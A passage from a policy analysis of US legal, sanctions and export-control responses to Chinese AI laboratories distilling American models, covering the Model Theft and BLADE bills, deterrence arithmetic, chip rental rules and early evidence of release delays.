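Foreign AI developers are most vulnerable to losing computing power. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing overseas. That would be a severe penalty, but an Entity List entry might not impose it, because rented computing is also a service and the listing may not cover services.

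### What blocking sanctions add

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat, freeze the property of those responsible and ban transactions with them. The ban covers services, so an American company could not lawfully sell AI model outputs, cloud computing or payment processing to a sanctioned laboratory. Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

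The president may not need a new law to sanction foreign actors for distilling AI models. A 2015 executive order, since amended, already lets the Treasury freeze the assets of foreigners responsible for serious online thefts of trade secrets. Using it against distillation depends on whether distillation counts as theft of a trade secret. A new emergency declaration, or a law with its own definition of the offence, would avoid that question.

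Blocking sanctions could also hurt the companies they are meant to protect, because the Treasury can fine an American business for dealing with a blocked party even if the business did not know who its customer was. If Moonshot were under such sanctions and bought Claude's answers through a reseller, Anthropic could be in violation despite being the victim of the distillation. The Treasury is usually more lenient with companies that have good compliance systems, so AI companies would probably adopt stricter identity checks for all customers.

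Just Security proposes that the government escalate gradually. It would first put the responsible laboratories on the Entity List, then create a sanctions programme for distillation with some intermediate penalties. If the campaigns continued, it would block the laboratories completely and pursue the proxy operators that supply them. The argument for government action is that private defences still let the laboratories benefit greatly with almost no consequences.

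### Who counts as an attacker under the Model Theft bill

Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the Model Theft bill on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a "model extraction attack" means extracting the capabilities of a closed-source model without permission in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The extraction must also involve at least one of the following:

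- getting around technical, contractual, identity or geographic controls;
- using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- breaking terms that specifically forbid using the model's answers to train another model.

This definition is the bill's main legal contribution. The government would not have to show that a developer had lost a trade secret or that a court would enforce the developer's terms of use. A foreign customer who used a real name, paid in full and trained a rival model in breach of the terms would count as an attacker. The terms would therefore largely determine who could face sanctions, and the developer can change them at any time.

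The model must have an American owner that keeps its weights private and controls access to it. Training on GPT-oss-20b, the open-weight model in the September advisory, would not count.

The bill would let officials infer a customer's purpose from circumstances such as the volume and pattern of queries, their focus on particular skills, the coordinated use of several accounts, and timing that matches another model's development schedule. Anthropic's evidence against MiniMax includes most of these. But a company that tests many models before choosing one could produce some of the same signs. The bill as introduced sets no standard of proof and provides no procedure for contesting a decision.

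The penalties apply to "entities of concern". These include companies based in China or Russia, companies they control, and companies from other countries under American arms embargoes if the government designates the country. They also include any other foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, however few queries it uses. A Canadian university group that trained a small model on a few thousand answers, in breach of the terms of use, would be covered, while an American company that did the same on a vast scale would not. This lends some support to Beijing's charge of a double standard, although a developer can at least sue an American company in an American court.

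*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) calls the bill a strong starting point but proposes targeted changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research or slow American innovation. The bill's exemption covers only training that the developer's terms or permission allow, so it does little for researchers whose projects the terms forbid. Limiting the bill to activity above a minimum scale would help, as would exempting published academic work, though a laboratory could try to disguise a commercial project as research.

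### Deadlines, a list and a vote

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to determine who carried out extraction attacks and who supplied the accounts used in them. It would also have to identify any foreign government agencies that gave material help, estimate the number of attempted attacks over the previous two years, and assess their economic and security consequences. Congress would receive an unclassified report a month later, possibly with a classified annex, followed by annual updates for three years.

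This assessment may be the most useful part of the bill. Just Security notes that the public record does not show how much any particular laboratory relies on distillation, and that detailed findings would help the government match its response to each company's conduct. They would also let outsiders test the agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development. The assessment's usefulness depends on how much evidence the government declassifies, since officials could meet the deadline with a short public summary and put all the significant findings in the annex.

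The bill's public list would name only attackers who had conducted or directed an attack "in the past year", though names could stay up for as long as five years. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026 and the agencies took the full 180 days, they would finish on 29 June 2027. On the most natural reading, the list would then cover attacks since the end of June 2026. Based on the published dates, DeepSeek, MiniMax, StepFun and Alibaba would be left off unless they had continued or resumed their attacks, while Moonshot and perhaps Z.AI would still be covered.

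The Entity List clause has a similar limit. It requires the agencies that decide on listings to hold a majority vote within 210 days, but only on attacks that take place after the assessment is complete. If the assessment takes the full 180 days, the vote covers at most 30 days of attacks. One argument for this limit is that it spares companies that stop when the law passes. But the bill sets no deadline for voting on later attacks. The vote would also cover affiliates that are at least half owned by an attacker, which makes it harder for the attacker to continue under another company's name.

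The bill's sanctions clause covers past attacks as well as new ones. It allows, but does not require, the president to block an attacker's property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, with exceptions for food, medicine, humanitarian aid and intelligence work. The Bureau of Industry and Security could list any of the companies under its existing powers. The bill therefore adds a definition, an investigation and a duty to vote, but lets the president decide whether to punish anyone.

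The bill's clauses also treat resellers unevenly. The public list would not include a company that only supplied accounts. The Entity List vote could cover a foreign reseller based anywhere, but blocking sanctions apply only to entities of concern. They would apparently not cover a Singapore reseller that did no distilling itself and was not controlled by anyone in China. The bill protects services that help people in China or Russia reach the open internet for free expression, which matters because resellers can use the same technical tools.

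### Progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April by 43 votes to none, according to IAPS. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, records that the committee amended it before approving it and lists no vote by the full House. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost the government about $35 million through 2031.

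Huizenga then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation, which Congress nearly always passes. His 16 June proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), moved responsibility for the assessment and the list of attackers from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The definitions, the Entity List vote and the optional sanctions were the same as in the April text.

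The attempt appears to have failed in the House. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the floor amendments, and Huizenga's entry is about sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate's version was still stalled.

Two weeks later, on 5 August, four senators introduced a counterpart, the BLADE Act. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) has almost the same stated purpose as the House bill. According to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), the bill would direct the government to identify and expose foreign distillers and work with industry on detection, and would authorise export controls and financial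 sanctions. Hagerty, a Republican, has two Democratic co-sponsors. GovInfo's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the Banking Committee is considering the bill. The committee's chair, Tim Scott, is the fourth sponsor, which should help the bill's chances of a hearing.

It is unclear whether either proposal will become law this year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December, has nine divisions, none named after the Model Theft bill or the BLADE Act. Huizenga's amendment would have given his bill its own division. Similar provisions could still appear in the division on the State Department or in "Other Matters". If they do not, both bills will lapse with this Congress unless the two chambers pass them separately in the few weeks left.

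### The listings that Washington held back

The government's handling of DeepSeek, though not a case about model theft, is the best evidence of how readily it would punish a large Chinese AI company. In June 2026 Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved more than 100 companies for the Entity List in 2025, including DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. Stan, citing that report, writes that the Trump administration held off on listing them, wary of escalating tensions with Beijing. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, connects the delay to Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping.

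DeepSeek was accused of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, an accusation at least as serious as distillation. The officials who normally decide on Entity List additions reviewed the case and agreed with it in a vote, but the listing stalled before publication. The Model Theft bill would require a vote on distillers, but it would not require the administration to publish anything on the Entity List.

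*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of October, the government had put no Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. BIS added companies to the list in November, but over chip diversion. The October sanctions on Zhisuan and the MiraclePlus companies concerned Google's documents. They show that the administration will penalise Chinese companies over stolen AI secrets during talks with Beijing, at least when the companies are small and the penalty is light.

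### Would the threat of penalties work?

In the simplest account of deterrence, a company weighs the probability of punishment times its cost against the gain from breaking the rule. For distillation the probability needs some care, because a Chinese laboratory might face American penalties whether or not it distils. The condition is then

$$(p_1 - p_0) \times C > G$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance that the government punishes the laboratory if it distils, $p_0$ is the chance that the government punishes it even if it doesn't, $C$ is the laboratory's loss from being punished, and $G$ is its gain from distilling. If $p_0$ is zero, this reduces to the simple version.

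Suppose distillation is worth $100 million to a laboratory. The costs below are invented to show how the required probability changes with the penalty.

| Penalty | Cost to the laboratory | How much distilling must raise the chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on American investment | $100 million | No increase is enough |
| Entity List | $400 million | More than 25 percentage points |
| Blocking sanctions | $2 billion | More than 5 percentage points |

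A president tends to be less likely to impose a harsher penalty, because it can also do great damage at home, and the laboratories know this. The harshest penalty may therefore not be the most practical, even though it would need to be only slightly likely to deter them.

The withheld listings suggest that $p_1$ is low, and they also show why $p_0$ matters. If DeepSeek expects the United States to list it eventually over its alleged military ties, it loses very little by distilling as well. With a 40% chance of listing if it distils and a 30% chance if it does not, the expected cost of distilling is a tenth of $400 million, or $40 million, well below the gain in the example. Z.AI is an extreme case because it is already listed, so the government cannot use listing as a threat. The government could offer to remove Z.AI from the list, but American officials would find that hard to justify.

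The same difficulty applies to Moonshot, which worries about losing access to overseas computing. A threat to cut off that access because of distillation might well deter the company. But if the United States cuts it off whether or not Moonshot distills American models, in order to slow China down, the loss may delay Moonshot's next model but gives the company no reason to stop querying American ones.

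Advocates of escalation can fairly reply that nobody has yet imposed a serious penalty for distillation, so the campaigns that continued after April show only that warnings were too weak. They also argue that a first listing could change what every other laboratory expects. Just Security also defends the president's discretion, because he can postpone sanctions, attach conditions to them or use them in negotiations, and an automatic penalty would remove all three options. With that discretion, he could spare a laboratory that ended its campaign and gave up its fraudulent accounts.

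Sceptics can answer that discretion also lets a president trade the penalty for something unrelated, as the withheld listings suggest. A bargain would also be hard to police. If a developer stops seeing Moonshot's queries, Moonshot may only have found a better reseller. The threat is untested, as the advocates say, but it will stay weak until the government punishes a company specifically for distillation and says what the company could do to end the punishment.

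The appropriate penalty depends on how much distillation matters to Chinese AI development. If it is the core of that development, $G$ is enormous, and a laboratory might accept almost any sanction rather than give it up. If it is only a useful supplement, a modest and reliable penalty could be enough, but there would be less reason to accept major drawbacks in order to impose one. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group allied with the think tank FDD, takes the first view, arguing that the Model Theft bill closes a loophole through which China gets around chip controls by distilling American models "instead of training its own". This is overstated because a distilled model still has to be trained, but distillation reduces the amount of training needed, which helps a laboratory that is short of chips.

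### Costs at home

Many American businesses build products on Chinese open-weight models. Adding a developer to the Entity List would not stop them from downloading its models, because the listing restricts what people send to the company, not what they receive from it. Blocking sanctions could prevent such downloads. If they were imposed on Moonshot, a business that pays it to run Kimi would have to stop, and one that has already built a product on the published weights would need legal advice.

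It is unclear whether the president could use IEEPA to ban free downloads of model weights. The law does not let the president ban imports of "informational materials", such as books and films, and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. No court appears to have decided whether the exemption covers model weights.

Cloud companies would bear a heavier burden because they would have to check whether a customer was a listed laboratory or an affiliate of one. Industry groups have already complained about this. Just Security accepts the complaint as legitimate and suggests ways to limit the damage, including general licences, which are standing permissions for a category of transactions, and time to end existing contracts. A general licence could, for example, let Americans keep using weights that a company had published before the sanctions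 began. This would protect American users without weakening the policy much, since a laboratory earns nothing directly from a free download.

Sanctions also cannot withdraw a model that the sanctioned company has already published. Other Chinese laboratories, which the sanctions do not cover, can learn from it, and a Taiwanese research institute cited by Just Security describes capabilities spreading through the Chinese industry in this way. Advocates see this as a reason to act before more models are released, while sceptics see it as a sign that sanctions would always come too late.

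### Beijing's response

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the September accusations, and Washington has reason to take the threat seriously. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Ten days later China announced sweeping new controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. By November each government had agreed to suspend its measure for a year. The deal also covered other disputes, but as part of it the United States gave up a change to the Entity List in return for relief from China's export controls.

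Such retaliation hurts people with no part in the dispute. A carmaker that cannot buy magnets gains nothing from stopping Moonshot, and it will lobby against the sanctions. Blocking Alibaba would be riskier than blocking Moonshot, which is a startup. Alibaba is one of China's largest companies and has many American shareholders, so blocking it would hurt American savers and be much more likely to provoke Beijing. But a policy that punished only the safer targets would miss the largest alleged campaign, since Anthropic attributes more exchanges to Alibaba than to the other three companies it has accused combined.

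Advocates of penalties can fairly argue that if the threat of retaliation always stops a penalty, Chinese companies have no reason to take American warnings seriously, and each unpunished campaign weakens the next warning. But withdrawing a listing after six weeks of Chinese pressure would damage Washington's credibility more than never imposing one. The argument therefore favors penalties the government is prepared to keep in place, which may not be the harshest ones.

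Targeting resellers is the option least likely to cause a crisis, because they are small and Beijing has less reason to defend them. Many also depend on payment companies and cloud services that American sanctions can reach. New resellers would replace those shut down, so enforcement would raise the price of access without ending it. To pursue resellers properly, Congress would need to add them to the Model Theft bill's public list and extend the bill's blocking sanctions to independent resellers in third countries.

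## How these measures compare with export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, more than three years before it accused anyone of industrial-scale distillation. Prosecutions, account bans and sanctions are meant to stop a rival from taking information, while export controls are meant to leave the rival without enough computing power to make full use of that information, however the rival got it. In November 2026 the government extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

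### A control on weights that nobody enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, gives each type of sensitive item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Suppliers must apply for permission to send these items to certain countries or customers.

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), which would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world. The rule also added a control, ECCN 4E091, on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly thirty times the computing that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, and excluded published weights.

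The weights control would have done little against theft, because it relied on licence applications, which thieves would not make. It mattered more for developers that lawfully keep or run their models in foreign data centres, since BIS could have refused them a licence or set conditions.

No developer ever had to comply with the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of its requirements, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The control on weights, ECCN 4E091, stayed in the regulations for eighteen more months until the November 2026 rule removed it. No export control now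 applies specifically to weights, though other export rules, such as the Entity List, can still cover them.

### Chips for sale and chips for rent

Policy on selling chips to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration required licences for the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and in July it said it would grant them. In December President Trump announced he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200.

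The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out that decision in January 2026 through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now considers license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance, the export rules' measure of computing power, below 21,000. It also set a limit on memory bandwidth and named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. Sellers have to check their customers, have the chips tested by a third party and list remote users.

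Chinese companies could rent advanced chips more easily than they could buy them. Exporters already needed a licence to send the chips anywhere in the world if the recipient was headquartered in China, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to Chinese customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. He argues that most of what the newspaper described was a system the US government had chosen, for good reasons.

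The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this route with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. They also need a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if they file monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

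Several details make the rule harder to avoid. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule counts the combined computing power of "linked" data centres, which share work through a network. It also applies when an operator buys chips to serve other customers but later rents them to Chinese ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

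The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as software that suggests products to online shoppers. This spares retailers and social media companies, but data-centre operators will have to know what their Chinese customers are running.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may challenge them.

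### How many chips the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so the threshold works out as

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} = \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 of them reach the threshold.

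For comparison, the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP (total processing performance) per year, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H200s, though the exception covered shipments to a customer rather than computing power rented to Chinese companies.

With 758 chips, a laboratory could still carry out a training run on the scale of late 2024. DeepSeek reported that pre-training V3 took 2.66 million hours of chip time on the H800, which has about the same raw computing power as the H200 but slower connections between chips. The run took less than two months on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips and would take nearly five months on 758. However, the threshold would severely limit a company trying to build a successor to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.

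A laboratory might also rent smaller amounts from several operators whose data centres are not linked. Splitting one pre-training run this way is difficult because the chips constantly exchange results, but serving customers and generating attempts for reinforcement learning are easier to split. Because the rule regulates exports, it does not appear to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

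### The Megaspeed listings

Five days after the rule took effect, the Commerce Department put seven companies on the Entity List over suspected diversion of AI chips to China. Six were affiliated with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud-computing group, and the seventh was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. An Alibaba spokesperson called the listing "erroneous" and denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

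The case shows that investigators can trace chips in ways they cannot trace a model's answers. They asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. But the investigation was slow. It began in 2024, and Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list in June 2025, seventeen months before the government acted. In *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, Shilov (2026) questions whether the listing makes much sense now. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, Leong (2026) mentions a $7.5 billion gap in chips that points to other intermediaries.

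Outsiders cannot always tell smuggling from rental. Speedmatrix, one of the listed Megaspeed companies, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba only used them remotely, this was a rental of the kind the November rule now restricts, rather than a shipment to China.

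### Is answering a query an export?

Answering a query from abroad generally does not count as an export under the current rules because the customer is buying a service. For the same reason, the Entity List does not stop a listed company from using Claude. According to Mondaq, BIS has held for nearly twenty years that providing cloud computing is not an export either. An answer could still be an export if it contained controlled technical information, such as a method for making advanced chips, but the licence requirement would then depend on that information and not on the use of the model.

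The November rule does not change this. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access to powerful chips as an export, which reasonably summarises its purpose but not how it works. The supplier needs a licence for the chips because of how somebody will use them. A Chinese company that queries Claude uses American chips for a few seconds at a time but does not get the use of a data centre.

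The temporary export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 were an exception. They suggest that officials are willing to use export law to restrict access to a model they consider dangerous, but officials have not made such restrictions the general rule for queries from China.

Congress could change how export controls apply to cloud computing. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, and a bipartisan group of senators has sponsored a Senate version, but the bill was still pending in early December. According to *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, it would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. BIS might then be able to restrict rentals inside the United States as well. Whether it could also restrict ordinary queries, on the ground that each one uses a controlled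 chip, would depend on the bill's final text and BIS's rules.

A legal ban on queries from China would make the resellers' business more clearly illegal under American law, which would help prosecutors, but developers would still have to find the accounts.

### The measures side by side

The chip rules are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Commerce cited when it issued the November rule without the usual advance notice, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

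| Measure | What it controls | Legal basis | Who must act | How evasion is detected | Cost to US firms | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Shipments of advanced chips | Export Control Reform Act | Chip and server sellers | Sales records, inspections | Lost sales | Chinese developers are short of chips, despite large-scale smuggling |
| November 2026 rule | Chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Export Control Reform Act | Chip sellers, data-centre operators | Checks on customers and their owners | Delayed orders, monthly reports | Early signs in the market; forecasts of delay |
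| Weights control of 2025 | Transfers of closed weights abroad | Export Control Reform Act | Developers, cloud companies | Never tested | Preparation only | None |
| Prosecution | Theft of confidential files | Economic Espionage Act | Investigators, with victims' help | Access logs, tips | Investigations, court time | A few convictions; no measure of deterrence |
| Information sharing | Nothing; it is voluntary | 2015 information-sharing act, in part | Developers, agencies | Comparison of accounts and traffic | Staff time, antitrust risk | No public measure |
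| Technical defences | Queries and hidden reasoning | Developers' own terms | Developers, resellers of access | Linked accounts, unusual traffic | Wrongly blocked customers | Good results in OpenAI's tests; one reported Chinese delay |
| Penalties for distillation | Dealings with named companies | Existing sanctions and export laws; pending bills | President, Commerce, Treasury | Intelligence, developers' logs | Screening, lost business | None yet imposed |

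Defences against distillation and chip controls impose costs on different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for the defences and also benefit from them. Chip controls protect the same developers from Chinese competition, but Nvidia, server makers and cloud companies lose sales. This helps explain why Anthropic has long supported chip controls while much of the hardware industry resists them. It is also a reason to treat both sides' estimates of the benefits with caution.

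A chip is also much easier to count than a query, because it has a serial number, uses electricity and has a physical location. Even so, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. The estimate excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. It comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on where AI chips go. Smuggling would still be a serious problem for chip controls if the true figure were half as large.

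The government's restrictions on chip rentals are hard to enforce for some of the same reasons as restrictions on distillation. A Chinese laboratory can rent chips through a company registered in Singapore, much as it can buy queries through a reseller, and the operator has to find out who is behind the customer. But one large chip rental is easier to investigate than 25,000 accounts that each send a few dozen queries a day. At the $7.19 an hour that The Business Times gives for Nvidia's B300 chip in late November, renting 200 of them for a year would cost about $12.6 million.

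A control on rentals can also take effect sooner than the other measures, because a laboratory loses access to rented computing power when the operator ends the contract. Smuggled chips keep working for years, and a laboratory can keep copied answers indefinitely.

### Does distillation undo chip controls?

Some advocates of tougher action argue that distillation cancels out the chip controls, because a laboratory that copies an American model's answers no longer needs the computing power that the controls deny it. FDD Action made a version of this argument in support of the Model Theft bill. The argument holds only if the controls leave Chinese laboratories short of chips, copying answers saves computing power, and the saving is large enough to make up for the shortage.

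Leong's guest Jing Yang, the Asia bureau chief of The Information, says DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than they can spend on the computing power available to them. Smuggling and overseas rentals have made this shortage less severe than the export controls were meant to make it, but they have not ended it.

Copied answers also save some computing power, though the direct saving is small. As a rule of thumb, a model uses about two operations per active parameter to write a token, and training on a token takes about six. By the higher estimate based on Anthropic's figures, MiniMax collected 325 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. If the teacher and the student are the same size, the computing power needed to write the copied answers, as a share of that needed for pre-training, is

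$$\frac{2 \times 325 \text{ billion}}{6 \times 14.8 \text{ trillion}} \approx 0.7\%$$

With a teacher ten times as large, the share would be about 7%. The indirect reduction in computing may matter more. A laboratory without a teacher has to generate many attempts at a hard problem to get one worth learning from. If it needed twenty attempts for each good one, producing the same data with a model of the student's size would take about 15% of the pre-training budget. The laboratory would also need more experiments to learn what makes good training data, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how much computing that would take.

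The claim that distillation saves enough computing power to make up for a shortage of chips is the weakest. Saving 15% of one training run does not help a company catch up with a rival that has several times as many chips. Distillation also does little to reduce the number of chips a company needs after training, because every answer it sells uses computing power. A distilled model can be smaller than the model it learned from, and therefore cheaper to run, but companies at the frontier have been making their models larger.

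In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) supports action against fraudulent extraction but thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington would like to believe. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating agents to the company's own engineers. He thinks ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

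Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. If published, that evidence could help show that copied answers were used in training, but it would not show how much computing power they saved. On the public evidence, distillation weakens the chip controls but does not cancel them out.

### Do chip controls limit distillation?

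Chip controls limit the training of a student model as a whole, but they hardly limit the distillation step. This weakens the argument that they already deal with distillation because a student model needs chips to learn from copied answers.

MiniMax's 325 billion tokens would be about 2.2% of the text that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Training a model of V3's size on them would take the same share of V3's 2.66 million pre-training chip-hours, or about 58,500. A laboratory with 758 H200s, just enough to reach the November rule's threshold, could finish in a little over three days. Longer texts and repeated passes through the data would extend this to weeks at most. Lù and Reddy trained their small web agent on four to eight chips, which no export control could realistically prevent.

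Chip controls have much more influence over the rest of the process. The laboratory needs a strong base model before it can make good use of the answers, and it needs more computing power for reinforcement learning afterwards. It can download an open-weight base model, which is enough for a company that wants a competent coding assistant. A company that wants to match the best American models has to train a larger and better model than the open ones available to it, and a shortage of chips makes that harder.

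Chip controls limit how much a laboratory can gain from copied answers, but they do little to stop it from collecting them. Developers would still need their own defences even if the controls worked perfectly.

### Do chip controls encourage distillation?

Critics reply that export controls have made the problem worse. A laboratory that cannot buy enough chips looks for other ways to improve its models, and an American model's answers are cheap, plentiful and available through resellers. Yang's observation about DeepSeek and Moonshot fits this account, since a company with money but too few chips can still buy answers. The accusation that Z.AI distilled American models after BIS had put it on the Entity List fits too.

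But laboratories with plenty of chips are also tempted to distil rivals' models. Musk's xAI, which partly distilled OpenAI's models, has some of the world's largest data centres, and Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest campaign, runs a major cloud business. Copied answers cost far less than a leading training run, so a company might well buy them even if it had enough chips.

A chip shortage could also make copied answers less useful, because a laboratory needs chips to test the answers, train on them and improve the result through reinforcement learning. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how severe the shortage is, since a company with slightly too few chips may distil more, but one with almost none cannot do much with the data.

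The critics are probably right that export controls encourage distillation to some degree, but there is no good evidence that lifting the controls would end it. Developers could help test the critics' claim by publishing counts of suspected distillation from before and after the November rule. A rise would fit the claim, although better detection would also raise the counts.

### Early evidence of delay

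The best public evidence about both policies is a Reuters report that The Business Times carried on 26 November 2026. Reuters reported that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the delay was partly because of increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and that the new limits on computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

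Moonshot is more worried about chips. The same report is the source of its forecast that release intervals would grow from six months to twelve or more without overseas computing. A simple calculation shows how dependent on foreign data centres that would make it. If the time needed for a new model is inversely proportional to computing power, and a share $s$ of that power is overseas, losing it changes the interval between releases by

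$$\frac{\text{new interval}}{\text{old interval}} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

If the interval doubles, $s$ is one half, so Moonshot would be getting at least half of its computing power from abroad. This is only a rough guide, because Moonshot could keep to a faster schedule by building smaller models, and some of the delay might come from moving its work to different chips.

The two accounts are not equally well supported. Two people told Reuters that GLM-5.5 was late, but only one blamed the safeguards. All the sources were anonymous, so readers cannot judge their knowledge or motives. Someone close to Z.AI might prefer to blame American companies rather than its engineers. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters. Moonshot's figure is a forecast that assumes the loss of all its overseas computing. The November rule does not go that far, since operators can still provide computing power below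 the threshold or apply for licences.

The rule is unlikely to explain much of the delay, which had already happened when the report appeared. The rule was only a week old then, and data centres that already served Chinese customers had until February to get a licence, although some operators may have cut customers off early. The older restrictions are harder to rule out, since Z.AI had been on the Entity List for almost two years. The size of GLM-5.5 may also have contributed. At about three trillion parameters, it is four times the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, and developers everywhere miss deadlines when they attempt such a large increase.

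The safeguards are a plausible cause of the delay. In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell steeply, and the advisory accuses Z.AI of seeking chain-of-thought data in particular. But nobody has published how much delay the safeguards caused, or said what data Z.AI had been unable to get.

The November rule had quicker effects on the chip market. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since BIS issued the rule, and says Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Banks also put related loans on hold. Not all of the $12.58 billion is a loss to American companies, because many of the data centres have Asian owners and some orders may only be late. The hourly rental price of a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, and The Business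 Times reports that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price drop is what one would expect if Chinese companies were losing access, though it could have other causes.

If the chips go to American customers instead, the cost to the United States may be modest. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones would damage American interests. They doubt that politicians have thought through the consequences.

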